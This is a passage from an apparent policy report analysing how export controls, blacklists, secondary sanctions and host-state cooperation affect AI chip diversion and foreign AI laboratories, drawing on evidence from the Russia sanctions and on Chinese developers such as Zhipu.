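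The results varied with how easily Russia could find another maker. Before the war it bought about $20 million of integrated circuits a month from the Netherlands, but $63 million in December 2021, apparently to stockpile them. Hong Kong has since become its main source, but sells it less than the Netherlands alone used to. But Russia increased its imports of computer-controlled machine tools by switching from Western to Chinese suppliers.

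#### The routes

Ribakova (2025), in *Export Controls and Technology Transfer*, uses Russian customs records for 2023 to show where Russia's imports of priority goods came from. Chinese companies made just under half of them in China. Another 18% were Western companies' goods made elsewhere and then sold or shipped from China, and 16% came from Western companies' factories in China. Overall, 42% of these imports got around or broke the coalition's export controls.

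Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell about 80% more steeply than exports of other goods, while exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by an extra 30%. The increase replaced only a small fraction of the lost trade overall, though it was large for some products. Some of these goods never reached their stated destination. An exporter could send a crate to Kazakhstan by road through Russia, and Kazakhstan would never record its arrival. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) estimates that such shipments made up about half of the abnormal EU and British exports to the three countries.

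#### The net effect

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of the overall effect. It combines the sanctions lists of 35 countries with Russian customs records and the accounts of more than two million Russian firms. It compares sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion, which helps to separate the effect of the sanctions from the general disruption of the war.

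- Imports of banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 55% relative to other imports.
- Imports of the same products from friendly countries rose by nearly 150%. About two thirds of that rise consisted of goods originally made in the sanctioning countries.
- Counting all sources, imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% through 2023.
- Firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology about 20%.

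Rerouting therefore made up for about half of the loss. The 27% fall is smaller than the KSE Institute's figure partly because it covers thousands of products instead of 50 and is measured against other goods instead of the pre-war level.

Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) seem more pessimistic in *Working Around Sanctions*, which found that countries outside the coalition had fully replaced the lost supply for two thirds of strategic products. But they count products, while the KSE Institute measures dollar value, and the total value can still fall a long way if the products Russia couldn't replace were the expensive ones.

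#### The price

Russia paid Chinese sellers about four times what their other customers paid in 2025. That estimate depends heavily on how the researchers combine very different products, and Russia already paid a premium before the war. Across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. Western brands seem to have carried their own mark-up. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues found that prices of goods under Western trademarks rose by up to 35 percentage points more than those of similar goods under neutral trademarks.

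High prices would matter much more to an AI laboratory than to an arms factory. A missile may need a few dozen chips, and paying four times as much for them adds little to its cost. For a laboratory buying 10,000 AI chips that normally sell for $35,000 each, the same markup would raise the bill from $350 million to $1.4 billion. Sanctions that only raise chip prices could therefore limit the size of the models a laboratory trains, even if many smugglers stay in business.

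### What the threat to banks added

The December 2023 order came almost two years after the export controls, so its effect should be distinguishable from theirs in the figures. Early signs of an effect were strong. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb cites reports of banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia delaying or refusing Russian payments. China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were nearly 16% lower than a year earlier, according to a June article in The Moscow Times (2024), which also mentions an anonymous businessman's claim that about 80% of payments to China were being returned.

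The effect on total trade soon looked much smaller. Russia's imports from China fell by only a little over 1% in the first half of 2024. In September The Moscow Times (2024) reported that payments worth billions of yuan were stuck, but mostly for smaller businesses and sellers of consumer goods. Payments in "priority areas" still went through, and Chinese technology exporters had less trouble. The order seems to have disrupted ordinary trade more than the trade it was meant to stop. Risinger and Hilgenstock also found no immediate rise in the premium that Russia paid China. A rise would have been a sign that payments had become riskier to handle.

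The best evidence that the threat of secondary sanctions works comes from India. Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of one group of electronic goods from India in an average month of 2023. Purchases reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Adeyemo had reportedly written to the Indian Banks' Association in July, warning it about such transactions. Imports kept rising for a month after the letter, perhaps because traders were finishing existing orders, and Risinger and colleagues note that India and Russia had their own reasons to adjust their trade. Even so, a 95% fall in one month is hard to explain unless the banks responded to the warning.

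The US government achieved most of this without punishing a bank. Two months after issuing the order, it had not sanctioned any banks under it. In January 2025 it acted against Keremet Bank, a small bank in Kyrgyzstan.

### Cost, activity and policy

People who argue about whether sanctions "work" often have different aims in mind. A government may want to raise the cost of an activity, stop it, or make the target change its policy. Egorov and colleagues similarly distinguish economic warfare, which weakens the target's capacity, from coercion, which seeks a concession. Sanctions on Russia clearly raised its costs and reduced its supply of important goods, but they did not stop that supply or make Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Ukrainian officials regularly find Western parts in Russian weapons.

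Most research on how often sanctions succeed looks at whether the target changed its policy. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott studied 115 uses of sanctions. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a result of 9 or more as a success, and 40 cases (about 35%) met that threshold.

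Robert Pape reexamined the same 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided 18, that the target had not made the demanded concession in eight, that six were trade disputes, and that three were unclear. That left a success rate of under 5%. Elliott replied that sanctions and force often work together, and that Pape credited sanctions only when they worked alone.

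The dispute is partly about definitions, and Pape's is the better one for a regulator that doesn't intend to use military force to get models tested. But both counts leave out successful threats, because a target that gives in early never faces the sanctions. The size of the demand also matters. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and his co-authors put the success rate at about half for modest policy changes and about 30% for most larger ones. Asking a company to test its models is a modest demand, unlike asking China to give up military uses of AI.

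Denying a company American goods can make it comply under the right conditions, as happened with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In April 2018 BIS banned ZTE from receiving American goods because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance officers chosen by BIS for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July. The demands were specific, ZTE could meet them itself, and it had good reason to believe that meeting them would end the ban.

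The Entity List is harder to use this way. The committee that runs it can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can block a deal to remove a party. Still, the January 2025 rule that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, to support energy cooperation between the United States and India. A regulator that wants a laboratory to change its behaviour should state in the listing what the laboratory must do to be removed, and settle in advance who can approve the removal.

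### AI developers on the Entity List

BIS has listed several of China's leading AI developers, for different reasons. It listed Huawei in May 2019 over alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. That October it added the face recognition company SenseTime and the speech recognition company iFlytek over their alleged role in surveilling Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Zhipu's listing was the first of these to cite advanced AI research itself, which BIS said was helping to modernise China's military.

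| Company | Listed | Models trained afterwards | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | May 2019 | PanGu-α (2021) and later Pangu models | Its own Ascend chips |
| SenseTime | October 2019 | SenseNova (from 2023) | A large GPU cluster; no full public breakdown |
| iFlytek | October 2019 | Spark (from 2023) | Reportedly rented Nvidia A100s, then Huawei Ascend |
| Zhipu | January 2025 | GLM-Image and GLM-5 (2026) | Ascend for GLM-Image; accounts of GLM-5 differ |

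All four went on to train large models. Huawei trained PanGu-α, which has 200 billion parameters, on about 2,000 of its Ascend 910 chips. Huawei had announced the Ascend 910 in 2018, before the listing, so the listing didn't cause it to start designing AI chips.

SenseTime and iFlytek found ways around the list. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips and that SenseTime had bought restricted parts through intermediaries. Renting was generally legal at the time. In September 2025 BIS tried to make intermediaries less useful. Its new rule, as Cleary Gottlieb describes it, extended the list to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, during trade talks with China.

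iFlytek then moved its training to a large Huawei cluster, which it announced in October 2023. It later said that Ascend chips had at first been only about a fifth as efficient as Nvidia's for training its reasoning model, and that work with Huawei's engineers had raised this to nearly four fifths. This is some of the clearest evidence that a switch to Chinese hardware cost a listed developer time. But by then the country-wide chip controls also applied to iFlytek, so the Entity List can't take all the blame.

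#### Zhipu

After its listing, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said in a statement published by Geopolitechs that its business would not suffer materially. A company in its position would say this whether or not it was true, but Bloomberg (2025) pointed out that earlier bans already restricted Zhipu's access to the best American chips.

A year later Zhipu said that it had trained GLM-Image, an image-generation model, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026)). Accounts of GLM-5, its much larger language model, differ. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu trained it only on Ascend chips, but adds that the company had not confirmed this. Tom's Hardware later wrote that Zhipu says it trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Ascend 910B chips and no Nvidia hardware. In the business review of its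 *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under its stock-market name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu praises the speed of Chinese chips for running GLM models but doesn't mention training on them.

The figure of 100,000 chips is also surprisingly high. GLM-5 uses 40 billion adjustable numbers for each piece of text it processes, and it learned from 28.5 trillion pieces. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for its main training run at:

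6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An Ascend 910B performs at most about 320 trillion operations per second. At 30% of that speed, 100,000 of them would train GLM-5 in about eight days, and 10,000 would take less than three months. The 100,000 figure may cover several models and many experiments, or all the chips that Zhipu could draw on. By this calculation, Zhipu could have trained GLM-5 on a fairly modest number of Huawei chips.

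Zhipu has grown quickly since the listing. Its revenue rose 132% in 2025, to 724 million yuan, although its loss also grew, to 4.7 billion yuan. It has reported a shortage of computing power since February 2026 and has raised its prices. Zhipu links the shortage to a surge in demand, though the American controls could also be a cause.

#### How much the listings explain

When Zhipu was blacklisted in January 2025, no Chinese company could legally buy H100-class chips, so the blacklisting mainly cut it off from weaker chips, such as the H20, and other American products that rivals not on the blacklist could still buy. This disadvantage may have grown in January 2026, when BIS began considering licences for H200 sales to China case by case but kept a presumption of denial for Zhipu. The blacklisting also kept American investors from buying new shares in Zhipu's Hong Kong flotation that month,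 because a separate rule on investment in China is stricter for blacklisted companies.

Unlisted companies also moved toward Chinese chips. DeepSeek, which was not on the list, tried to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025 with encouragement from the Chinese authorities, but went back to Nvidia after technical problems, according to the Financial Times. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) connects American export controls with faster Chinese chip production, but that correlation is with the controls as a whole, not the listings alone. The listings probably made iFlytek and Zhipu switch to Chinese chips sooner. There is little evidence that the listings delayed either company's models more than the general controls did, and none of the four companies is known to have changed how it tests its models as a result.

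### Does overuse weaken the dollar?

Secondary sanctions depend on foreigners needing dollars. Critics argue that each new use gives countries another reason to build payment systems that avoid American banks, and so gradually weakens a power the US government can't easily replace.

Between January 2022 and December 2024, the share of Russia's exports paid for in the currencies of countries it calls "unfriendly", mainly the dollar and euro, fell from 87% to 18%. The share for imports fell from 67% to 18%. More than 90% of Russia's trade with China is now reportedly in yuan or roubles.

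Ribakova, who gives these figures, still considers the power of financial sanctions "very much intact". Russia now depends on the yuan, which China controls and which has run short in Russia at times of stress. Chinese banks also refused Russian payments in yuan after the December 2023 order, because they had dollar business elsewhere to protect. The dollar's global position has hardly changed. The Bank for International Settlements found that it was on one side of 89% of currency trades in 2025, slightly more than in 2022.

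Heavily sanctioned countries have moved away from the dollar, as critics of secondary sanctions warn, but nearly all others have so far kept using it, as defenders argue. Even so, a smuggling network needs only a few small banks with no American business to pay for several thousand chips. It would make sense for the US government to threaten banks only over large diversions and to use export licences for ordinary violations, because an operator needs Nvidia's chips whatever currency it pays in.

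### Who has something to lose

In case A, where an American company owns the foreign data centre, the government can punish the owner at home without these instruments. Listing a customer can still be useful, because every American provider then learns at once which company to look out for.

Blacklists and secondary sanctions are strongest in case B, where a local company in a third country rents American chips to a foreign laboratory. A customer at the November rule's threshold pays the operator about $13 million a year. If the operator has revenue of $260 million and a listing would ruin it, the customer isn't worth keeping once the yearly risk of a listing is above 5%. The actual break-even risk is lower, because the operator could rent the same chips to someone else. The operator probably also has loans in dollars, and its lenders would worry about secondary sanctions before it did. Malaysian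 companies appear to have already reacted to pressure over trade with Russia. Malaysia's exports of one group of priority goods to Russia peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025.

Blacklists and sanctions are less effective against an operator that exists mainly to serve a barred laboratory. Like the Bank of Kunlun, it has little other business to protect, and its owners can start again under a new name. Megaspeed's listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. With such a company, BIS needs to act before the chips arrive, and OFAC would do better to threaten its lenders and suppliers, because they have other business to protect.

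A laboratory based in a non-cooperating state has much less to lose from blacklisting than a data-centre owner in a third country. In case C, the laboratory may already be on the Entity List and get its American chips from smugglers, so another listing would change nothing. Sanctions can still reach the resellers in Singapore or Dubai and the banks that handle their payments, which would raise the price of the laboratory's next chips. The laboratory's own government may also forbid companies to comply with foreign sanctions. A bank with branches in both countries would then face penalties whichever government it obeyed.

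In case D, the laboratory uses domestic chips and can often manage without American suppliers or banks, so a regulator can mainly threaten its foreign sales. Zhipu says its services reach 218 countries and regions and more than 242,000 developers pay for its coding plan. Blocking sanctions could cut off its American customers and deter many others, along with the companies that process their payments. This threat would not work against a laboratory that sells only at home or works for its own government.

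## Winning or forcing the cooperation of host states

Sanctions and blacklists can hurt a foreign company, but only the host government can let inspectors into the company's data centre, seize its servers or prosecute its owner under local law. The US government can pay for that help, bargain for it in a trade agreement, or threaten governments that withhold it. Without an arrangement for working together, even friendly governments can fail to coordinate, as the United States and Singapore did over Megaspeed.

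### Chips in exchange for security terms

The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres but need American chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed an AI partnership with President Trump and promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent chips from being diverted. That November the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

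A deal with Qatar on 23 November 2026 is much larger. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). If they were all B300s, they would have more computing power than all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Qatar's national AI company, QAI, can receive up to 100,000, and American companies can install up to 200,000 in data centres they operate there. In return, Qatar accepts requirements on physical and remote access and on checking customers, and BIS monitors the data centres' compliance.

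Two thirds of the chips would therefore go to operators that the US government can already punish at home. The agreement helps most with the other third, over which Washington would otherwise have little leverage besides the chip licences. It also makes Qatar's government a party to the terms, so a refusal to admit inspectors would put the remaining deliveries at risk.

That leverage, like the leverage from staged licences, shrinks as deliveries approach the ceiling. By 2028 Qatar could have most of its chips, and American companies with billions of dollars of equipment there would lobby against any penalty that endangered it. A regulator that wants lasting cooperation has to withhold something, such as the next generation of chips.

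In July 2026 the US Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42 and the local operations of Amazon and xAI, so this is a very large exception to the licence requirement for the UAE. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the country also became the first Arab state in group A:5, a group of trusted partners in the US export rules.

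The department's stated reasons had little to do with how well the UAE guards chips. Freifeld quotes the department praising the UAE's "key role" in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, and citing trade and Emirati investment. Other governments could reasonably conclude that they would get chips faster by helping Washington elsewhere than by inspecting data centres. If the UAE later tolerated chip diversion, BIS would also have to persuade the rest of the US government to risk a military partnership over it.

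The publicly described terms of these deals mostly aim to keep China away from the chips. The same bargain could also be used to make developers comply with AI rules. Qatar, for instance, could agree that its data centre operators will refuse very large training jobs from developers who haven't tested their earlier models. A host government can write that duty into its own law and apply it to every operator on its territory, including those that don't use American chips.

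### Trade agreements and local permits

A government can promise cooperation as part of a wider trade deal, as Malaysia did. On 26 October 2025 it signed an agreement with the United States that kept a 19% American tariff on most of its goods but exempted many products. In the agreement, Malaysia promised to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from "backfilling", or making the sales that companies obeying the controls had given up.

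This clause covers far more than one licence condition could, but Malaysia still has to turn it into rules that its officials can enforce. Malaysian ministers also assured domestic critics that the country would keep its own say over what to restrict. China, Malaysia's largest trading partner, expressed grave concerns about the agreement a month later.

The bargain also depended on the tariffs. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law used to impose them did not authorise tariffs, which weakened Malaysia's reason for making the concession. The US government can impose tariffs under other laws, but a host state will be slower to change its export rules in exchange for relief from a tariff that a court may strike down.

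Malaysia had already acted under its own law. Since 14 July 2025, anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has needed a permit. Exporters must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the chips. The rule gives Malaysian police and customs officers a clear offence to investigate, while Singapore's police had to rely on the offence of making false declarations in the Megaspeed case. Malaysian prosecutors can also seize goods and compel witnesses in Malaysia, which American prosecutors can't do.

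However, a permit for chips leaving the country does not cover chips that stay in Johor and serve a Chinese laboratory over the internet. Its effectiveness also depends on how many shipments officials open. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends that BIS station officers with foreign governments and share data with customs authorities in diversion hubs, including Malaysia and the UAE. This is probably the cheapest help the United States could offer. Malaysian customs officers know what entered and left their ports, while BIS and the manufacturers know which serial numbers should still be in the country.

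Broader declarations commit governments to less. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology. It establishes a "common understanding" of what needs protection and proposes five working groups, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026). The signatories include Qatar, the UAE and Singapore (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

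Four days later, BIS imposed its new licence requirement on Singapore. It also imposed one on Malaysia, which had introduced its permits 16 months earlier. BIS may have had good reason to think neither country was stopping enough diversion. But a government deciding whether to spend money and political capital on helping the United States will notice that both countries were treated the same as Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, which had not signed the declaration.

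### The warning to states that tolerate evasion

In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the export control system. It also mentions Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved.

Some penalties would be easier for the US government to use than others. The Commerce Department can quickly extend the five-country licence requirement to a sixth country. Lowering a country's status would remove exemptions for many kinds of goods, so it would also hurt manufacturers that don't buy AI chips. Import restrictions would need a separate legal basis. The president can restrict imports that threaten national security after a Commerce Department investigation, but that law concerns harm from the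 imports themselves, so using it to punish lax policing of chips would probably lead to a lawsuit.

Import restrictions would nevertheless be the largest threat. The United States buys more than $50 billion of goods a year from Malaysia, and a 10% tariff on them would come to about $5 billion. If a proper inspection service cost Malaysia $20 million a year, the government should pay for it once it thinks the yearly risk of such a tariff is above:

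20 million ÷ 5 billion = 0.4%

But American importers would bear part of that tariff, and many of the goods are electronics that American companies need. Malaysia may therefore doubt that Washington would impose it. A government that gives in may also look weak to its voters and provoke China.

The rule's summary doesn't define "tolerate". A state might refuse to investigate, lack trained inspectors, or investigate honestly but fail to find enough evidence, as Singapore's police did with Alice Huang's declarations. Threats can change a state's refusal to investigate, but a state without inspectors needs training and money. If BIS punishes all three alike, host governments gain little by trying to investigate.

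### How the Financial Action Task Force applies pressure

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the standards for banks' customer checks, has used public lists to put pressure on governments since 2000. The FATF, which Lawfare describes as a 65-person body based in Paris, can't fine a country or send police. Its influence comes from its members, which include most of the large financial powers, and from the banks they regulate.

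A review works roughly as follows:

1. Experts from other governments compare the country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations.
2. They visit the country and judge whether the system works in practice, using 11 tests such as whether the authorities confiscate criminal money.
3. Member governments discuss the findings and publish a report with ratings.
4. A country with poor ratings usually gets a year to improve. If serious weaknesses remain, it agrees to a plan with deadlines and goes on the grey list.
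5. Once the country has carried out the plan, reviewers visit again, and the FATF removes it from the list.

Countries on the FATF's grey list, officially called "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring", have committed to fixing their weaknesses by agreed dates (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). Grey-listing doesn't restrict any transaction. The black list is for countries that haven't cooperated enough, and the FATF can call on other governments to act on those listings. On 30 October 2026 it kept Iran, North Korea and Burma on the black list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for closer checks on dealings with Burma.

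At the same meeting, the FATF removed Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from the grey list. Monaco had been listed for a little over two years. Vietnam, listed since June 2023, stayed on the list, and the FATF warned it about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Some governments can evidently tolerate being listed for years.

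#### New laws, weak enforcement

The lists seem to change laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime. Morse argues that banks moved money away from listed countries, which raised the cost of refusing to reform.

Passing a law is much easier than applying it. FATF (2022) reports that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but only 10% supervised banks and other businesses effectively. For beneficial ownership rules, which are meant to expose shell companies, 52% had adequate laws and 9% applied them with substantial effect. FATF criticizes many countries for taking a "tick box" approach.

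These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap between law and practice. The FATF updates a country's legal ratings when the country passes new laws, but the report's effectiveness scores date from each country's original review. The scores cover 120 of the 205 countries and territories in the system. Even so, old scores can't easily explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points on ownership, and the shell-company experiments described earlier also suggest that practice lags behind the law.

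A host state could treat chip controls similarly. Malaysia could pass a permit law within weeks to satisfy a demand for one, and then never refuse a permit. If BIS uses its threat, it should ask for results it can measure, such as how many data centres officials inspected, what share of the listed chips they found, and how quickly they answered a request about a missing shipment.

#### What a listing costs

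If banks and investors avoid listed countries, less money should flow into those countries after a listing. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a large fall in inflows at the time of grey-listing. They used a method called lasso to select, from many possible economic influences, those that best accounted for capital flows. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller fall.

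| Study | Data | Estimated effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse, as summarised by Kida and Paetzold | 39 countries, 10 of them grey-listed, 2010–2015 | Inflows to banks about 15–16% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | All capital inflows lower by 7.6% of GDP |
| Later rerun of Morse's model | 135 countries, 47 of them listed at some point | No statistically significant effect |
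| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank transactions, capital flows and currency trading | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

For a country with a quarterly GDP of $100 billion, Kida and Paetzold's estimate implies losing $7.6 billion of inflows in a quarter, and Lagarda and Verastegui's implies losing $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion. The estimates differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui try to isolate the effect of the formal listing, leaving out what banks had already done while the FATF was still evaluating the country.

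The rerun of Morse's model is the most serious challenge. Her original sample left out countries with missing economic data. When other researchers included them, the estimated fall in bank lending was only 2–3%, too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no significant fall in portfolio inflows, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. The researchers suggest that banks learn little from a country's place on the grey list because they consult many lists and buy detailed information about individual clients.

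Together, the studies make a modest average effect more plausible than a very large one. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall was concentrated in emerging economies that were open to trade and foreign capital, which describes Malaysia and Thailand better than China. An earlier study of payment records found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but showed no consistent change in the number they sent.

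Governments may reform because they fear a listing, even if it would do them little harm. The threat in the November rule has a firmer basis because BIS can withhold the chips itself, without relying on thousands of banks to react.

Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that only 40–70% of the lost inflows return after the FATF removes a country from its grey list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed. A host state has less reason to reform if the damage outlasts the listing. BIS could avoid this problem by ending a licence requirement on a set day and approving waiting orders at once. For this to encourage reform, BIS would also have to give each country a written plan, as the FATF does, so that Malaysia, for example, knew exactly what would take it off the list of five.

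### When China let inspectors in

China gave way to narrower pressure over end-use checks in 2022. American officials had long complained that the Chinese government didn't answer their requests for visits. On 7 October 2022 BIS announced a timetable with two steps:

- If the host government hasn't let a check go ahead within 60 days of a request, BIS starts putting the buyer on the Unverified List. Exporters then can't use licence exceptions to supply it, and need a signed statement from it before sending goods that don't require a licence.
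- If another 60 days pass without a check because of the government's inaction, BIS moves to put the buyer on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on 7 October 2022, among them the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, the second 60-day period began the same day for organisations already on the list, so Beijing had until early December to allow US checks on them.

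Checks then went ahead. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* reports that in December BIS removed 27 organisations, most of them Chinese, from the Unverified List after confirming that they were legitimate. The policy can't explain all of the checks, because BIS had removed nine Chinese organisations on the day it announced the timetable, so China must already have allowed some visits. But the number of removals tripled within about ten weeks, just as the deadline arrived, so the threat probably helped.

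China could agree easily for several reasons. BIS asked for visits to named companies, not for a change in Chinese policy. Those companies wanted American goods and had reason to press their own government. China could restore their access by arranging a visit, without admitting wrongdoing. The same threat failed with Russia, and in December 2022 BIS moved nine organisations there from the Unverified List to the Entity List because the government still prevented checks. By then, sanctions had already cut Russian buyers off from most American technology, so Russia had little to gain by cooperating.

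The method is hard on companies, since BIS can blacklist them for something only their government can change. BIS answers that it can't rule out diversion if nobody can inspect the goods, and its 2022 rule expressly allows for risks outside a company's control. Inspectors on these visits could confirm that a known buyer existed and had the goods, but they couldn't find smuggled chips.

The threat of adding data centre operators to US export-control lists could work well against a hesitant host government. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked on 1 March to visit a data centre in Johor and the Malaysian government did nothing, the operator would face being added to the Unverified List from 30 April and the Entity List from 29 June. The penalty would fall on one operator at a time, so Washington could carry out the threat without a trade war.

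### Laws that forbid obedience

A host state can also order its companies to ignore foreign rules. The EU adopted a blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. It also bars courts in the EU from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for losses the laws cause them. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying the foreign law can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

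The EU added renewed American sanctions on Iran to the annex of its blocking statute in August 2018, but the French oil company Total still left a large Iranian gas project that month. American banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing, and the EU could not replace them. The annex covers American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. The EU would have to add the American chip rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) before European cloud companies were required to ignore them.

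Since January 2021, China's commerce ministry has been able to order people and companies in China not to comply with foreign measures it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets the government freeze the assets of foreigners who help make or carry out discriminatory measures against China, and lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out such measures. Regulations issued in March 2025 spelled out more of the possible penalties.

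In May 2025, after BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US law, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who carried out or assisted the American measure might be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A German manufacturer with American suppliers and factories in China could be penalized in the United States for using Ascend chips, or in China for refusing them to comply with the American measure.

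### China copies the method

On 9 October 2025 China announced export controls modelled closely on the American ones. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. The new rules would have required foreign manufacturers to get a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. The comparable American threshold is 25% for most goods and destinations.

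China also claimed control over some products made abroad with its rare earth technology, as the United States does for American technology under the foreign direct product rule. China would have reviewed license applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its October controls until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended the Entity List ownership rule it had issued in September. China's threat had helped it win a concession on an American export control within a month, before the most far-reaching part of the Chinese controls was due to take effect.

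China's ability to retaliate is a serious problem for a strategy of pressure. In 2022 China gave up very little by allowing inspections, but in 2025 it could respond to a broader American rule by threatening supplies that American and allied factories needed. Most host states can't make a comparable threat, but they may still fear China's. Malaysia, for example, has to consider what Beijing might withhold if it helps Washington too openly. A regulator should therefore keep its demands narrow enough that a host government can meet them as ordinary customs or licensing work.

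### A company under two contrary laws

In 2018, Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary had to choose between following US sanctions on Iran and the EU blocking statute, which prohibits EU companies from complying with them. It provided telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, for about €2,000 a month. After the US government renewed its sanctions, the company ended the contracts early, and Bank Melli sued under the statute. The telecoms group earned about half its revenue in the United States, while the maximum German fine for obeying the sanctions was €500,000.

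In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the blocking statute applied even though no American official had ordered the company to drop the bank. A company could end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggested that it was obeying the sanctions, it had to prove it had another reason. The German court also had to consider whether forcing the company to continue the contract would cause it disproportionate losses.

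A company facing conflicting laws in two countries can ask one government for an exemption, divide its business between the two countries, or leave one of them. It may also obey the law that is more dangerous to break and say as little as possible about why. For example, if a Malaysian operator with property in China wants to drop Alibaba as a customer, it could tell Alibaba when the contract ends that no machines are available. The US regulator, BIS, gets the outcome it wanted, but an operator that has given a false reason won't want to tell it what Alibaba was running.

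BIS could make it easier for the operator to report honestly by keeping its reports confidential and licensing it to wind down the service over several months. The Malaysian government could help more by making its own data-centre permits conditional on the customer check. The operator could then tell Alibaba that it was obeying Malaysian law, though China might still object to that law.

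## Training inside a state that refuses to cooperate

A Chinese laboratory that trains a model in Inner Mongolia on chips it already has needs nothing from a foreign regulator. No foreign inspector can enter the building, and no court outside China can make the laboratory hand over its records. The US government and its allies can still influence the number and quality of the chips the laboratory gets next. China matters most because no other non-cooperating state makes AI chips in large numbers.

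### Where the chips come from

| Source | Newest figure | Can foreign governments still restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought before a ban | No reliable separate count | No |
| Licensed H200s | Sales started slowly in 2026 | Yes, one licence at a time |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | About 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 | Partly, by pursuing sellers and middlemen |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | About 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | Partly, through memory and machines |
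| Other Chinese chips | About 142,000 chips from Cambricon in 2025 | Partly, in the same way |

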